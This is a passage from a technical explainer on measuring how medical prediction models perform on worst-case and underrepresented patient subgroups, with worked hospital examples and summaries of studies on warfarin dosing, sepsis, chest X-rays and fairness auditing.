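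Li and colleagues estimate the worst-case loss in two stages. The tester first splits the labelled test records in two and uses one half to train a second model, $\hat\mu$, with any machine-learning method, to predict the assessed model's loss from $Z$. The tester then uses $\hat\mu$ to predict the loss for each patient in the other half and averages the highest fraction $\alpha$ of these predictions.

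Every error in $\hat\mu$ directly affects the estimate from this simple version, which Li and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose the second half has 1,000 patients, and $\hat\mu$ predicts a loss of 0.30 for the 50 older women and 0.18 for the 150 younger ones, when their real losses average 0.40 and 0.20. The estimate for the worst 20% is then 0.21, which is 0.04 too low.

The extended version in *Mathematics of Operations Research* adds a correction, which statisticians call debiasing:

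$$\hat W_\alpha = \min_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\right\} + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q\}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients in the second half, and $\hat q$ is the cut-off above which a patient counts as part of the worst share. The last term is the selected patients' average actual loss minus their average predicted loss. In the example, it is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04, which brings the estimate back to 0.25.

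When the cut-off selects exactly the chosen share, the predictions cancel out, leaving the average actual loss of the selected patients, so the predictions affect only who is selected. Mistakes near the cut-off barely affect the estimate, because patients just above it have almost the same risk as patients just below it. But if $\hat\mu$ ranked the older men above the younger women, the tester would select the wrong 150 people and get an estimate of 0.175. Errors of this kind make the estimate too low, since no other 20% can have a higher average loss than the worst 20%.

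To use all the records, the tester divides them into several parts, uses each part in turn in place of the second half, and averages the results. Li and colleagues prove that the error of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the error of the predicted losses shrinks only slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$. Their result also lets the tester compute a confidence interval.

The bounds for a finite number of records all contain the factor $1/\alpha$, so they are four times as wide for the worst 5% as for the worst 20%. One bound also grows with the complexity of the method that predicts the losses, which makes it useless for deep networks. Another replaces the complexity with the measured error of the predictions on new records, but one of its terms shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many records.

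To estimate $\alpha^*$, the tester tries different shares until the uncorrected loss estimate equals the acceptable loss. With high probability, the true $\alpha^*$ is either below a floor the tester chooses, such as 2%, or within a calculable percentage of the estimated share. That percentage grows as the floor approaches zero, and Li and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid this.

### Warfarin doses and satellite images

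The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can have serious side effects. Earlier work had shown that a linear model predicts the dose as well on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error to find out whether this was also true for the patients whose doses the models predicted least accurately.

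The comparison covered linear regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights), boosted trees and random forests. The attributes used to define subpopulations were all the model inputs, including genetic markers and existing conditions, and the loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose. The linear model closely matched the others at every subpopulation size down to 5% of patients, which supports choosing it for its simplicity. But all four models had a much higher loss on the worst 5% of patients, up to six times the average, so a hospital that only compared the models with each other would miss the problem.

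The satellite experiment tested whether the worst-case loss on old data could identify the model that did best on new data. Each model assigned images to 62 categories of land use. Li and colleagues used 76,863 images from before 2013 for training and other images from the same period to estimate the worst-case loss. They then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The attributes included location, year, cloud cover and the true category.

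Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One of these was trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a model for relying on features whose best use differs from place to place. The fourth was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

| Model | Accuracy, old images | Loss, old images | Accuracy, new images | Loss, new images | Accuracy, new images of Africa |
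|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

Choosing by average loss on the old images would have meant picking the IRM model. But the CLIP-based model had a lower worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subpopulation's share shrank, and it did best on the new images. Two further comparisons paired models with almost equal accuracy and average loss on the old images. In the first, a CLIP-based model had a loss of 3.47 over the worst 10% and an accuracy of 45% on the new images, compared with 5.05 and 40% for the other model. In the second, one model had a worst-case loss of 3.54 and an accuracy of 48% on the new images, compared with 6.07 and 45% for the other.

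The gaps in loss probably exaggerate the difference between the models. The main CLIP-based model originally had an average loss of only 1.6 on the old images. Li and colleagues raised it to match the worst of the other models, so that average loss would not reveal which model was better. They did this by changing the model's confidence, which doesn't affect the categories it chooses. If the change made the model less confident, it would also have reduced the largest losses. A useless model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of about 4.1 on every image, so no subpopulation would have a higher average loss than any other. The accuracy figures, which the change in confidence doesn't affect, also favour the CLIP-based models, but by 3 to 5 points over all the new images.

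Li and colleagues found another weakness in the first stage. The predicted losses often missed the most extreme actual losses, especially for the models that had learned from ImageNet. This did not change which model ranked best, because the error made the worse models look better than they were and they still ranked lower. An estimate that is too low is a more serious problem for a hospital that wants to know whether one model is safe enough.

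The old data included African images, so this experiment did not involve a missing group. The model selection worked because places that were hard to classify before 2013 remained hard later.

### Letting some attributes change and holding others fixed

The worst 20% in the hospital example is younger than the hospital's patients overall, so it would be ruled out if the mix of ages had to stay the same. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, propose a method that can account for such a limit. The tester names some variables whose distribution must stay fixed and others whose distribution may change. The method then searches for the subpopulation with the highest average loss among those that have the chosen size and the same distribution of the fixed variables as the full data.

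Suppose the hospital holds the age distribution fixed and lets sex vary. Patients under 65 make up 65% of the data, so they must also make up 65% of the worst 20%. The tester therefore takes the worst fifth of each age group. Among the younger patients, this fifth is all women, with an average loss of 0.20. The older group has too few women to fill its fifth, so the tester adds some men, and the average loss is 0.31. The weighted average of the two groups is 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 found without the restriction.

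Subbaswamy and colleagues studied how changes in medical practice could affect a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They built the model from data on 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, the rate was 23%. They held demographics and disease status fixed, let the ordering of tests vary, and estimated the model's worst accuracy using 10,000 patients from the first hospital. Among the worst 39% of those patients, the test rate was 23%, the same as at the second hospital. The model's estimated accuracy for this group was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which lay well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

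This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison between hospitals with similar patients. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The method was more informative about why the model did worse. In the worst subpopulations, having the test was a weaker sign of sepsis, so the model is likely to do worse in hospitals that test widely. Subbaswamy and colleagues state that the data must contain the situations of interest. Emergency department records cannot show how a model will do in intensive care, which involves events that never occur in an emergency department.

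### A dispute about the correction

To estimate the worst loss, Subbaswamy and colleagues predict both the conditional risk, $\hat\mu$, and the cut-off, $\hat\eta$, on one part of the data. On another part, they calculate

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big((\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)_+ + \mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu_i\ge\hat\eta_i\}\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\Big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is again the share of patients selected. (Their paper uses $\alpha$ for the share left out.) The formula closely resembles the one in the extended paper by Li and colleagues, who instead find the cut-off in the first term by minimising on the second part of the data.

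Li and colleagues argue that this difference is a mistake. Debiasing should make an estimate insensitive, to a first approximation, to small errors in everything fitted beforehand. They say that an estimator with a separately fitted cut-off also needs a correction for errors in the cut-off, which this one appears to lack. They also say that the proof of insensitivity is incorrect, partly because it cites a theorem about the slope of an optimised quantity when the formula involves no optimisation. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

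A simple calculation suggests that the estimator is sounder than this criticism implies. Suppose the conditional risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tester wants the worst 20%. The correct cut-off is 0.80 and the worst average is 0.90. If the tester knows the conditional risk but uses a cut-off of 0.79, the formula gives on average 0.79 + 5 × 0.21² / 2 = 0.90025. With a cut-off of 0.75, it gives 0.90625. An error five times larger in the cut-off makes the error in the result 25 times larger, as debiasing should, because the correct cut-off minimises the expression and the slope near a minimum is close to zero. If the predictions of risk are all too high by 0.01 and the cut-off is right, the result is 0.89975, so that error also has little effect.

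The published proof could still be faulty, and the calculation assumes that the conditional risk varies smoothly around the cut-off. Both papers make a similar assumption, which fails when the attributes are a few categories, so Subbaswamy and colleagues add a little random noise to the predicted losses in that case. For a hospital, the choice between the formulas probably matters less than a problem they share. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that methods that smooth their predictions can average away a small region with high losses and so underestimate the worst loss unless the dataset is large.

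A worst-case loss also doesn't identify the patients it comes from, and the hospital will want to know who they are. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024) therefore searches for the subgroups themselves in clinical data, where, according to the paper, many relevant groups overlap and have no labels.

### Whether training for the worst group makes the test unnecessary

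A developer could try to prevent high losses by training the model to do well on its worst group. Doing this for every subpopulation of a given size takes a lot of computation. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier algorithm for it has to solve a problem with $n^2$ variables at every training step, where $n$ is the number of records, so 10,000 records require 100 million variables. Developers more often use a list of groups, as in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which repeatedly shifts weight during training towards the groups on which the model is doing worst.

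In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested five versions of this idea on health records. They also tried training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, and choosing the model with the best result for its worst group. The largest dataset covered 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, and the models predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. On two other datasets, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients, the models predicted deaths in intensive care. The researchers defined groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

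No approach consistently did better than standard training on all the data. When predicting deaths at Stanford, the standard model had an AUC of 0.85 for women, 0.78 for men, and between 0.73 and 0.89 across age groups. Choosing models by their worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's. Equal sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for the two youngest age groups. When the groups were age bands, the DRO methods made ranking and calibration worse, particularly for younger patients.

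Pfohl and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants better results for a group may need more records from it or more informative measurements. They note that their datasets were large and their models flexible, so the methods might help more with small datasets or extreme imbalances. Every group they studied had records in the training data.

Their results also show that a high loss can reflect a high death rate. The loss they used, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, followed the death rate in each group much more closely than it followed AUC or calibration. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient their age group's death rate would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its average loss would be about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one, so a search for the worst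 subpopulation would still pick out the older patients. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* makes the general point that a model can perform unequally across subgroups without misestimating the risk of any of them. To allow for this, Pfohl and colleagues tried a version of the loss that subtracts the part due to the outcome rate alone.

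Training for the worst group can also harm a group that the developer left off the list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compare standard training, which minimises the average loss over everybody, with group DRO on an incomplete list. They prove that however the population is divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either the standard model is already among the best for the remaining groups, so group DRO cannot improve on it, or some model that is best for the remaining groups is worse than the standard model for the omitted one.

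An example with two groups shows why. Suppose the hospital's model has the lowest average loss that its type of model can achieve, 0.105, with a loss of 0.069 for men and 0.25 for women. If the developer lists only men and finds a model of the same type with a loss of 0.05 for them, its loss for women must be at least 0.325. Otherwise, its overall average would be below 0.105, which is impossible.

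The proof shows only that such a group exists, so other omitted groups may not suffer. It also assumes that the omitted group is in the training data but has no group label. If women are absent from the data, standard training does not include their losses in the average it minimises, so the proof does not bound those losses. A model trained for its worst group of men could then do better or worse on women than a standard model.

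Gourabathina and colleagues ran experiments on an international registry of heart patients in which some age and gender groups are underrepresented. Standard training had an accuracy of 93.3% in the worst group. IRM without group information reached only 89.9%, and two other methods meant to protect weak groups also fell well below standard training. The researchers' own method, which adjusts a trained model where its errors concentrate, improved on standard training by 0.9 points on the registry and by 6.1 points on a set of US intensive-care records. They could tell which methods helped and which did harm only because the test records had both outcomes and group labels.

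## Measuring error group by group when groups are small

Suppose the hospital has outcomes for 40 women aged 65 and over, and its model is wrong about 8 of them. The observed error rate is 20%, but another 40 women from the same population could easily give 12% or 28%. The hospital should therefore report a range as well, such as the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

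Here $\hat p$ is the observed error rate, $n$ is the number of patients, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. For 8 errors among 40 patients, it runs from about 10.5% to 34.8%. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of up to 15% can't yet tell whether the model is acceptable for these women.

There is often less evidence about a group than its number of patients suggests. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, so only people with the condition count towards it. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, therefore defines the effective sample size for comparing sensitivity between groups as the number of positive cases in the smaller group. At the event rate for women in the PROCAM update, 600 women would include only three or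 four heart attacks. If the model flagged three out of four, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 30% to 95%.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before use, reports results for subgroups with fewer than 30 patients but doesn't count them towards a pass or fail. This prevents decisions based on noise, but a model can pass with almost no evidence of how it performs on a small group.

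Repeated records from the same patient can also make chance differences between groups look significant. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, shuffled the race labels of patients in chest X-ray data, so that the groups differed only by chance. They compared the groups' false positive rates (the share of images without a condition that the model wrongly flags as having it). A test that treated every image as independent found a significant difference 52% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When they resampled whole patients with all their images, they found one 5.2% of the time.

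### The worst of many groups

Now suppose the hospital divides its patients into 20 groups of 40, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. The chance that a particular group has 8 or more errors is 4.2%. The chance that at least one group has that many is 1 − 0.958²⁰, or about 58%. On average, the worst group has an observed error rate of 19.6% and the best has 2.3%, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them.

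Real reports have the same problem. In one hospital studied by Lotfinia and colleagues, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst race groups was 0.060 across 117 models. They calculated that chance alone would produce a median gap of 0.046. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that many common measures of the gaps between groups are statistically biased, and proposes a corrected estimate of the variance between groups. On a real dataset, differences that were significant under the uncorrected measures were no longer significant after the correction.

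### Intervals that hold for all groups at once

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a mistake equally among the groups. With 20 groups, each interval needs 99.75% confidence to give at least 95% confidence that all 20 are correct. The interval for 8 errors in 40 examples then widens to 7.4%–43.7%.

This is wasteful when groups overlap. The results for women and for women over 65 tend to be too high or too low together, so the correction doesn't need to treat them as separate chances to be wrong. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this with the bootstrap, which draws records from the test data at random, with replacement, to imitate collecting the data again. For each imitation, the tester calculates how far every group's result moves from its original value, rescales these movements for group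 size, and keeps the largest. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of the largest movements, $t^*$, gives a lower bound for every group:

$$\epsilon_{lb}(G)=\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\hat P(G)^2}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon(G)$ is the observed difference between group $G$ and a target such as the overall average, $\hat P(G)$ is the group's share of the test data, and $\hat s(G)$ is the rescaling factor. Upper bounds work the same way. In large samples, the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong is 5%.

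In one example with 4,000 artificial records, a model gave ranges meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked this over 1,275 overlapping intervals of a single input that ran from 0 to 5. They could state with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

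The rescaling made the bounds slightly looser for the largest groups but usable for a much wider range of sizes. Without it, they were useless for all but the largest groups. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a group's share multiplies its margin by about 1.4 until the share reaches a chosen minimum, such as 1%. Below that minimum, each halving multiplies the margin by 4. The formula gives no bound for a group with no test records, because its share is zero.

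They also offer a less strict procedure for flagging groups with poor results, because wrongly flagging a group usually does less harm than wrongly reporting that the model works well for it. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They looked for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of flags that were false to 10%.

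*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same definition of disparity but certifies a model if the interval for the disparity contains zero. An interval computed from a handful of women is so wide that it will usually contain zero, so a model tested on less data passes more easily. Requiring the whole interval to lie within a tolerable range would be safer. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also argues for measures that encourage developers to collect more data.

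### Borrowing strength from other groups

Wide intervals are honest, but the hospital still needs a best estimate. The naive one is each group's own error rate, which is very noisy in small groups. The pooled one gives every group the overall error rate, which is stable but ignores any real differences. A compromise is to shrink each group's result towards the overall average:

$$\hat\mu_g=\frac{n_g\tau^2}{n_g\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,y_g+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_g\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\theta$$

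Here $y_g$ is the group's observed error rate, $n_g$ its number of patients, $\theta$ the average error rate, $\sigma^2$ the variance between individual patients, and $\tau^2$ the variance between the groups' true error rates. Suppose $\theta$ is 10%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.09 and $\tau$ is 5 percentage points. If a group's observed rate is 20%, the estimate is 15.3% for a group of 40 patients and 19.2% for a group of 400.

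*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to groups defined by several attributes. It assumes that the error rate for women over 65, for example, combines an effect shared by everybody, an effect of sex, an effect of age and a remainder specific to that combination. Data on younger women and older men therefore help to estimate the rate for women over 65. The method sets the size of each kind of effect by minimising an estimate of the final results' error, which can be calculated without knowing the true rates.

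Hospitals that use the same model can also contribute by sharing only each group's average and number of records, so no patient's data leaves the hospital. In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, SureMap with data from a single client (such as one hospital) was always competitive with strong earlier methods and sometimes much better. Adding data from other clients, even just one, significantly improved accuracy in every setting.

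*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes another method, which narrowed confidence intervals by up to 20%, and the intervals still contained the true value as often as they should. In one application, the intervals remained wide and overlapped for most groups. According to the paper, the sample was too small to support a conclusion, and the overlap should not be taken as evidence of equal performance.

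Shrinkage needs particular care with a group that was absent from training. If the other groups are mostly men, it pulls the estimated error rate for women towards the rate for people the model has learned about, which makes a serious problem look milder. When a group has no test records either, the naive estimate that Khodak and colleagues use for comparison is the overall average, so the hospital's figure for women would contain no information about women. Data from a hospital that treats women would be much better.

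### Growing a tree on one half and measuring it on the other

If the hospital doesn't know which groups to report, it can train an error tree, a decision tree that predicts whether the model will be right or wrong about each patient, and report the error in each leaf. But the tree chooses splits that make errors look concentrated, so the high error in its worst leaf is partly due to chance. If the tree chose the worst of the 20 groups above, the reported error would average 19.6% when the true rate is 10%.

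The hospital can avoid this by growing the tree on half of the labelled records and measuring error in its leaves on the other half. If a leaf is chosen using only the first half, its expected error on the second half is its true error rate of 10%. Li and colleagues split their data for the same reason when they estimate average losses in the worst tail of patients.

Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. The Wilson interval for a leaf with 16 errors among 80 patients is 12.7%–30.0%, but it widens to 10.5%–34.8% for 8 errors among 40. Splitting also doesn't help if the hospital measures all 20 leaves on the second half and then reports whichever looks worst, in which case it still needs intervals that hold for all the leaves at once.

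### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

An error tree has readable rules but can miss a combination of attributes when none of them matters alone. Slice-finding methods for tables can test combinations directly, but ten attributes with five values each give 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that searching a rich collection of groups for unequal treatment is equivalent to the general learning problem of predicting the model's decisions from people's attributes slightly better than a trivial guess. Other slice-finding methods cluster images or text by content. They don't need recorded attributes, but somebody has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common.

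Missing attributes are common in medicine. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that fewer than 4% of approved US medical AI devices reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% reported age subgroups.

They therefore tested a clustering method on a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays from the CheXpertPlus collection. They used 178,684 images to train the model, 22,263 to find the groups and 22,281 to measure performance in each group. CLIP, a general image model, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The method used these numbers and the cardiomegaly model's predictions, but not the true diagnoses, to divide the images into 15 clusters. It then assigned each test image to a cluster.

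Bissoto and colleagues compared each cluster with all the remaining test images, using Wilson intervals and a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 clusters and sensitivity in 7. Among 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, accuracy differed significantly in 8 and sensitivity in 6. The table compares some of these groups. Specificity is the share of condition-free images that the model correctly classifies as negative.

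| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Patients over 60 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Black patients | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Cluster A5: positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Cluster A10: positive predictions, pacemakers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Cluster A9: women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
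| Cluster A0: men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The most striking gap is partly a result of how the groups were formed. The clustering used the model's predictions, and A5 consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as positive. Any such group has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, whoever the patients are. Restricting a group to images with similar scores also tends to lower its AUC. A5's results are therefore not directly comparable with those for groups defined by age or race.

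A0 is more useful because it seems to correspond to a type of patient. The model's accuracy on A0 is above average, but it misses about nine in ten cases of cardiomegaly there (the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 0 to 0.20). Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients for manual assessment.

The intervals may also be too narrow, since they treat images as independent. In the CheXpert test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used, 29,318 images came from only 9,810 patients.

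In a separate check, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made each more common in images with the disease. The method separated all four combinations of marks and recovered the resulting performance gaps, which is good evidence that it can find strong, visible patterns. An analysis based on only one mark missed much larger gaps caused by the other. On the real data, replacing CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images produced gaps of similar size but different clusters, including one of older patients with a sensitivity of 0.17, so a single search does not find every group on which the model performs poorly.

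They also retrained the model to protect cluster A10. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the increase could be due to chance.

A search like this could reveal that a model fails on women even if nobody recorded each person's sex, as long as the images used to find and measure the groups include women.

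### Equal AUC, unequal errors

A0 looks good on accuracy and terrible on sensitivity. AUC can be misleading too, because it measures only ranking within a group. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in each group below, and women's scores are 10 points lower than men's:

| | Men | Women, same threshold | Women, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the condition | 50 | 40 | 40 |
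| Average score without it | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold for a positive result | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern across many chest X-ray models. At each of two US hospitals, none of 117 models had a significant difference in AUC between race groups. But with one threshold for all patients, the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 images without the condition.

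Groups with fewer false positives often had more missed cases. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically flagged 13% of images without the condition for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients. They detected 50% and 70% of images with the condition, respectively. Training the underlying image networks on racially balanced data did not remove the gap in false positives.

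Finding no significant differences in AUC doesn't prove that the models ranked patients equally well in every group. For a typical model at the first hospital, a gap smaller than about 0.08 wouldn't have been significant, even before correction for multiple tests. AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. When the researchers combined patients from all hospitals, AUC differed significantly by race in 40 models, so they recommend reporting each hospital separately.

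AUC is still useful for comparing groups with different disease rates. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses it as the main fairness measure for this reason, but acknowledges that a complete clinical assessment also needs sensitivity and specificity at thresholds doctors would use. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), on predicting deaths in hospital, found that the assessment of a fairness intervention can depend on the measure used. Choosing between interventions requires judging how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

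### Prevalence, labels and fairness

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present the statistical toolbox *meval* for subgroup analysis, stress that testers need measures that allow valid comparisons between groups with different outcome rates. If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups, 67% of its positive results are correct in the group where 20% of people have the condition, but only 14% are correct in the group where 2% do.

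The recorded outcomes may also be less reliable for one group. Suppose 100 women have heart attacks but doctors miss 20 of the heart attacks, so the records show only 80. If the model flags those 80 and misses the same 20 as the doctors, its recorded sensitivity is 100%, although its real sensitivity is 80%. More records with the same fault would reduce the statistical uncertainty but not correct this overestimate.

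Even with perfect records, unequal results don't by themselves show that a model is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* proves that in several common situations, the best possible model still performs differently across groups because their risks are distributed differently. Suppose a model predicts everybody's true risk exactly, which is either 5% or 25%, and flags anyone above 20%. Half of the men and a tenth of the women have the higher risk. The model flags 83% of the men who become ill and 36% of the women who do. Its false positive rate is 44% for men and 8% for women. Yet it treats men and women with the same risk identically, and equalising these rates would require treating men and women with the same risk differently.

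This argument assumes that the aim is accurate prediction for every group and that the records are accurate and represent the people the model will serve. It is also easy to misapply to a group missing from the training data. According to the paper, reweighting patients to match their inputs can't distinguish a poor fit from a difference that would remain even with the best model. For example, the model might do badly on women with low haemoglobin only because its training data contained no such values.

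The hospital should therefore check calibration before it changes the threshold for women. If about 20% of the women with an estimated risk of 20% have the complication, the model's lower sensitivity for women may just reflect their lower risk. If 35% do, the model underestimates their risk, and the hospital should correct the estimates or lower the threshold. Good calibration is not enough, since the model could still rank women's risks badly. If only 10 of the 40 older women have estimates near the threshold, the hospital will need more records to tell a rate of 20% from one of 35%.

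## Experiments that leave a group out of training and test on it

Suppose the hospital collects those extra records and finds that its model is worse for women than for men. The cause may be that the training data contained no women, or that the complication is harder to predict in women. In the second case, a model trained on women would do no better. To find out, the hospital can train such a model and test both on the same women.

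An exclusion experiment deliberately removes a group from the training data and then tests the model on that group. Researchers need labelled records from the group for both training and testing, so they usually exclude groups that large public collections already contain, most often one sex.

### What the comparison isolates

In the usual design, researchers fix the number of training records and the test patients, and vary only the group's share of the training records, down to zero. Suppose the hospital does this and gets the following AUCs:

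| Training records | Tested on men | Tested on women |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Half men, half women | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| All women | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Leaving women out of training lowers their score by 0.03, the difference between the top and bottom of their column. The gap between the sexes in the top row is much larger, at 0.08. Even if each sex had its own model, women would score 0.83 and men 0.88, so 0.05 of the gap has a cause other than women's absence from training.

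If the hospital deleted the women from a mixed dataset, the model would have fewer records to learn from and could get worse for everybody. Keeping the total number of records fixed prevents this, but the experiment then measures the effect of replacing women with men. A hospital that wants to know what 500 women would add to its existing 5,000 men should train a model on all 5,500.

The test patients must also stay the same. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, a study of COVID-19 detection, compares models trained on 11 mixes of men and women, from no men to all men in steps of 10 percentage points. It tests each model on the images left out of its training set, so the test patients change with the mix, and some of the difference between two models may come from the patients.

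Even a careful design cannot separate the effect of leaving out a group from the effects of everything correlated with it. The women in a collection may be older than the men, further along in their disease or scanned on different machines, so removing them also changes the mix of ages, disease stages and machines in the training data. Researchers can match the groups on such traits, but only if the records include them. They can also repeat the experiment with new random splits, but these reshuffle the same patients, so the variation between splits understates how much the results would change with new patients.

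### Chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases. Their main collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. Each of 20 random splits used 48,568 images, with the same number of images of each disease for men and women. Networks trained only on men had a consistently lower AUC on women than networks trained only on women. Likewise, networks trained only on women had a consistently lower AUC on men than networks trained only on men. The pattern was the same with two other types of network and with a second collection, CheXpert, which had 27,147 images per split.

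Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, the model's average AUC for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with balanced training. But a balanced model did not differ significantly from one trained entirely on the tested sex, so replacing half of the women's images with men's did not detectably reduce performance on women.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues re-examined both collections with training sets that were 0%, 50% and 100% female. Some patients had a single X-ray and others had as many as 184, so a few people could dominate both training and testing. To prevent this, they kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if one existed. They split the data ten times and trained a separate network for each disease.

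Networks often did not perform better on the sex that made up most of their training data. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), networks tested on the NIH images performed better on men even when all the training images were of women, and those tested on CheXpert performed better on women whatever the mix of men and women in training.

This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to. Larrazabal and colleagues compare two models on the same sex, while Weng and colleagues mostly compare the two sexes under the same model. In the hospital's table, the model trained on women does better on men (0.85) than on women (0.83), so the majority has no advantage. But the score for women drops by 0.03 when the training data leaves them out. Weng and colleagues conclude that the training mix affects each sex's results, strongly for some diseases, but does not fully explain the gap between the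 sexes.

Weng and colleagues also found evidence of faulty labels. Both collections take their diagnoses from written reports by automatic text analysis, which can turn "no change from previous" into "no finding" even if the previous X-ray showed a disease. Choosing a diseased image for each patient where possible gave clearly better results than choosing one at random, especially on the NIH data. They think this is because it avoids many of the mislabelled images. But their rule also counts a patient as healthy only if none of the patient's X-rays shows the disease, which could make healthy and diseased patients easier to tell apart even with perfect labels.

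### Brain scans

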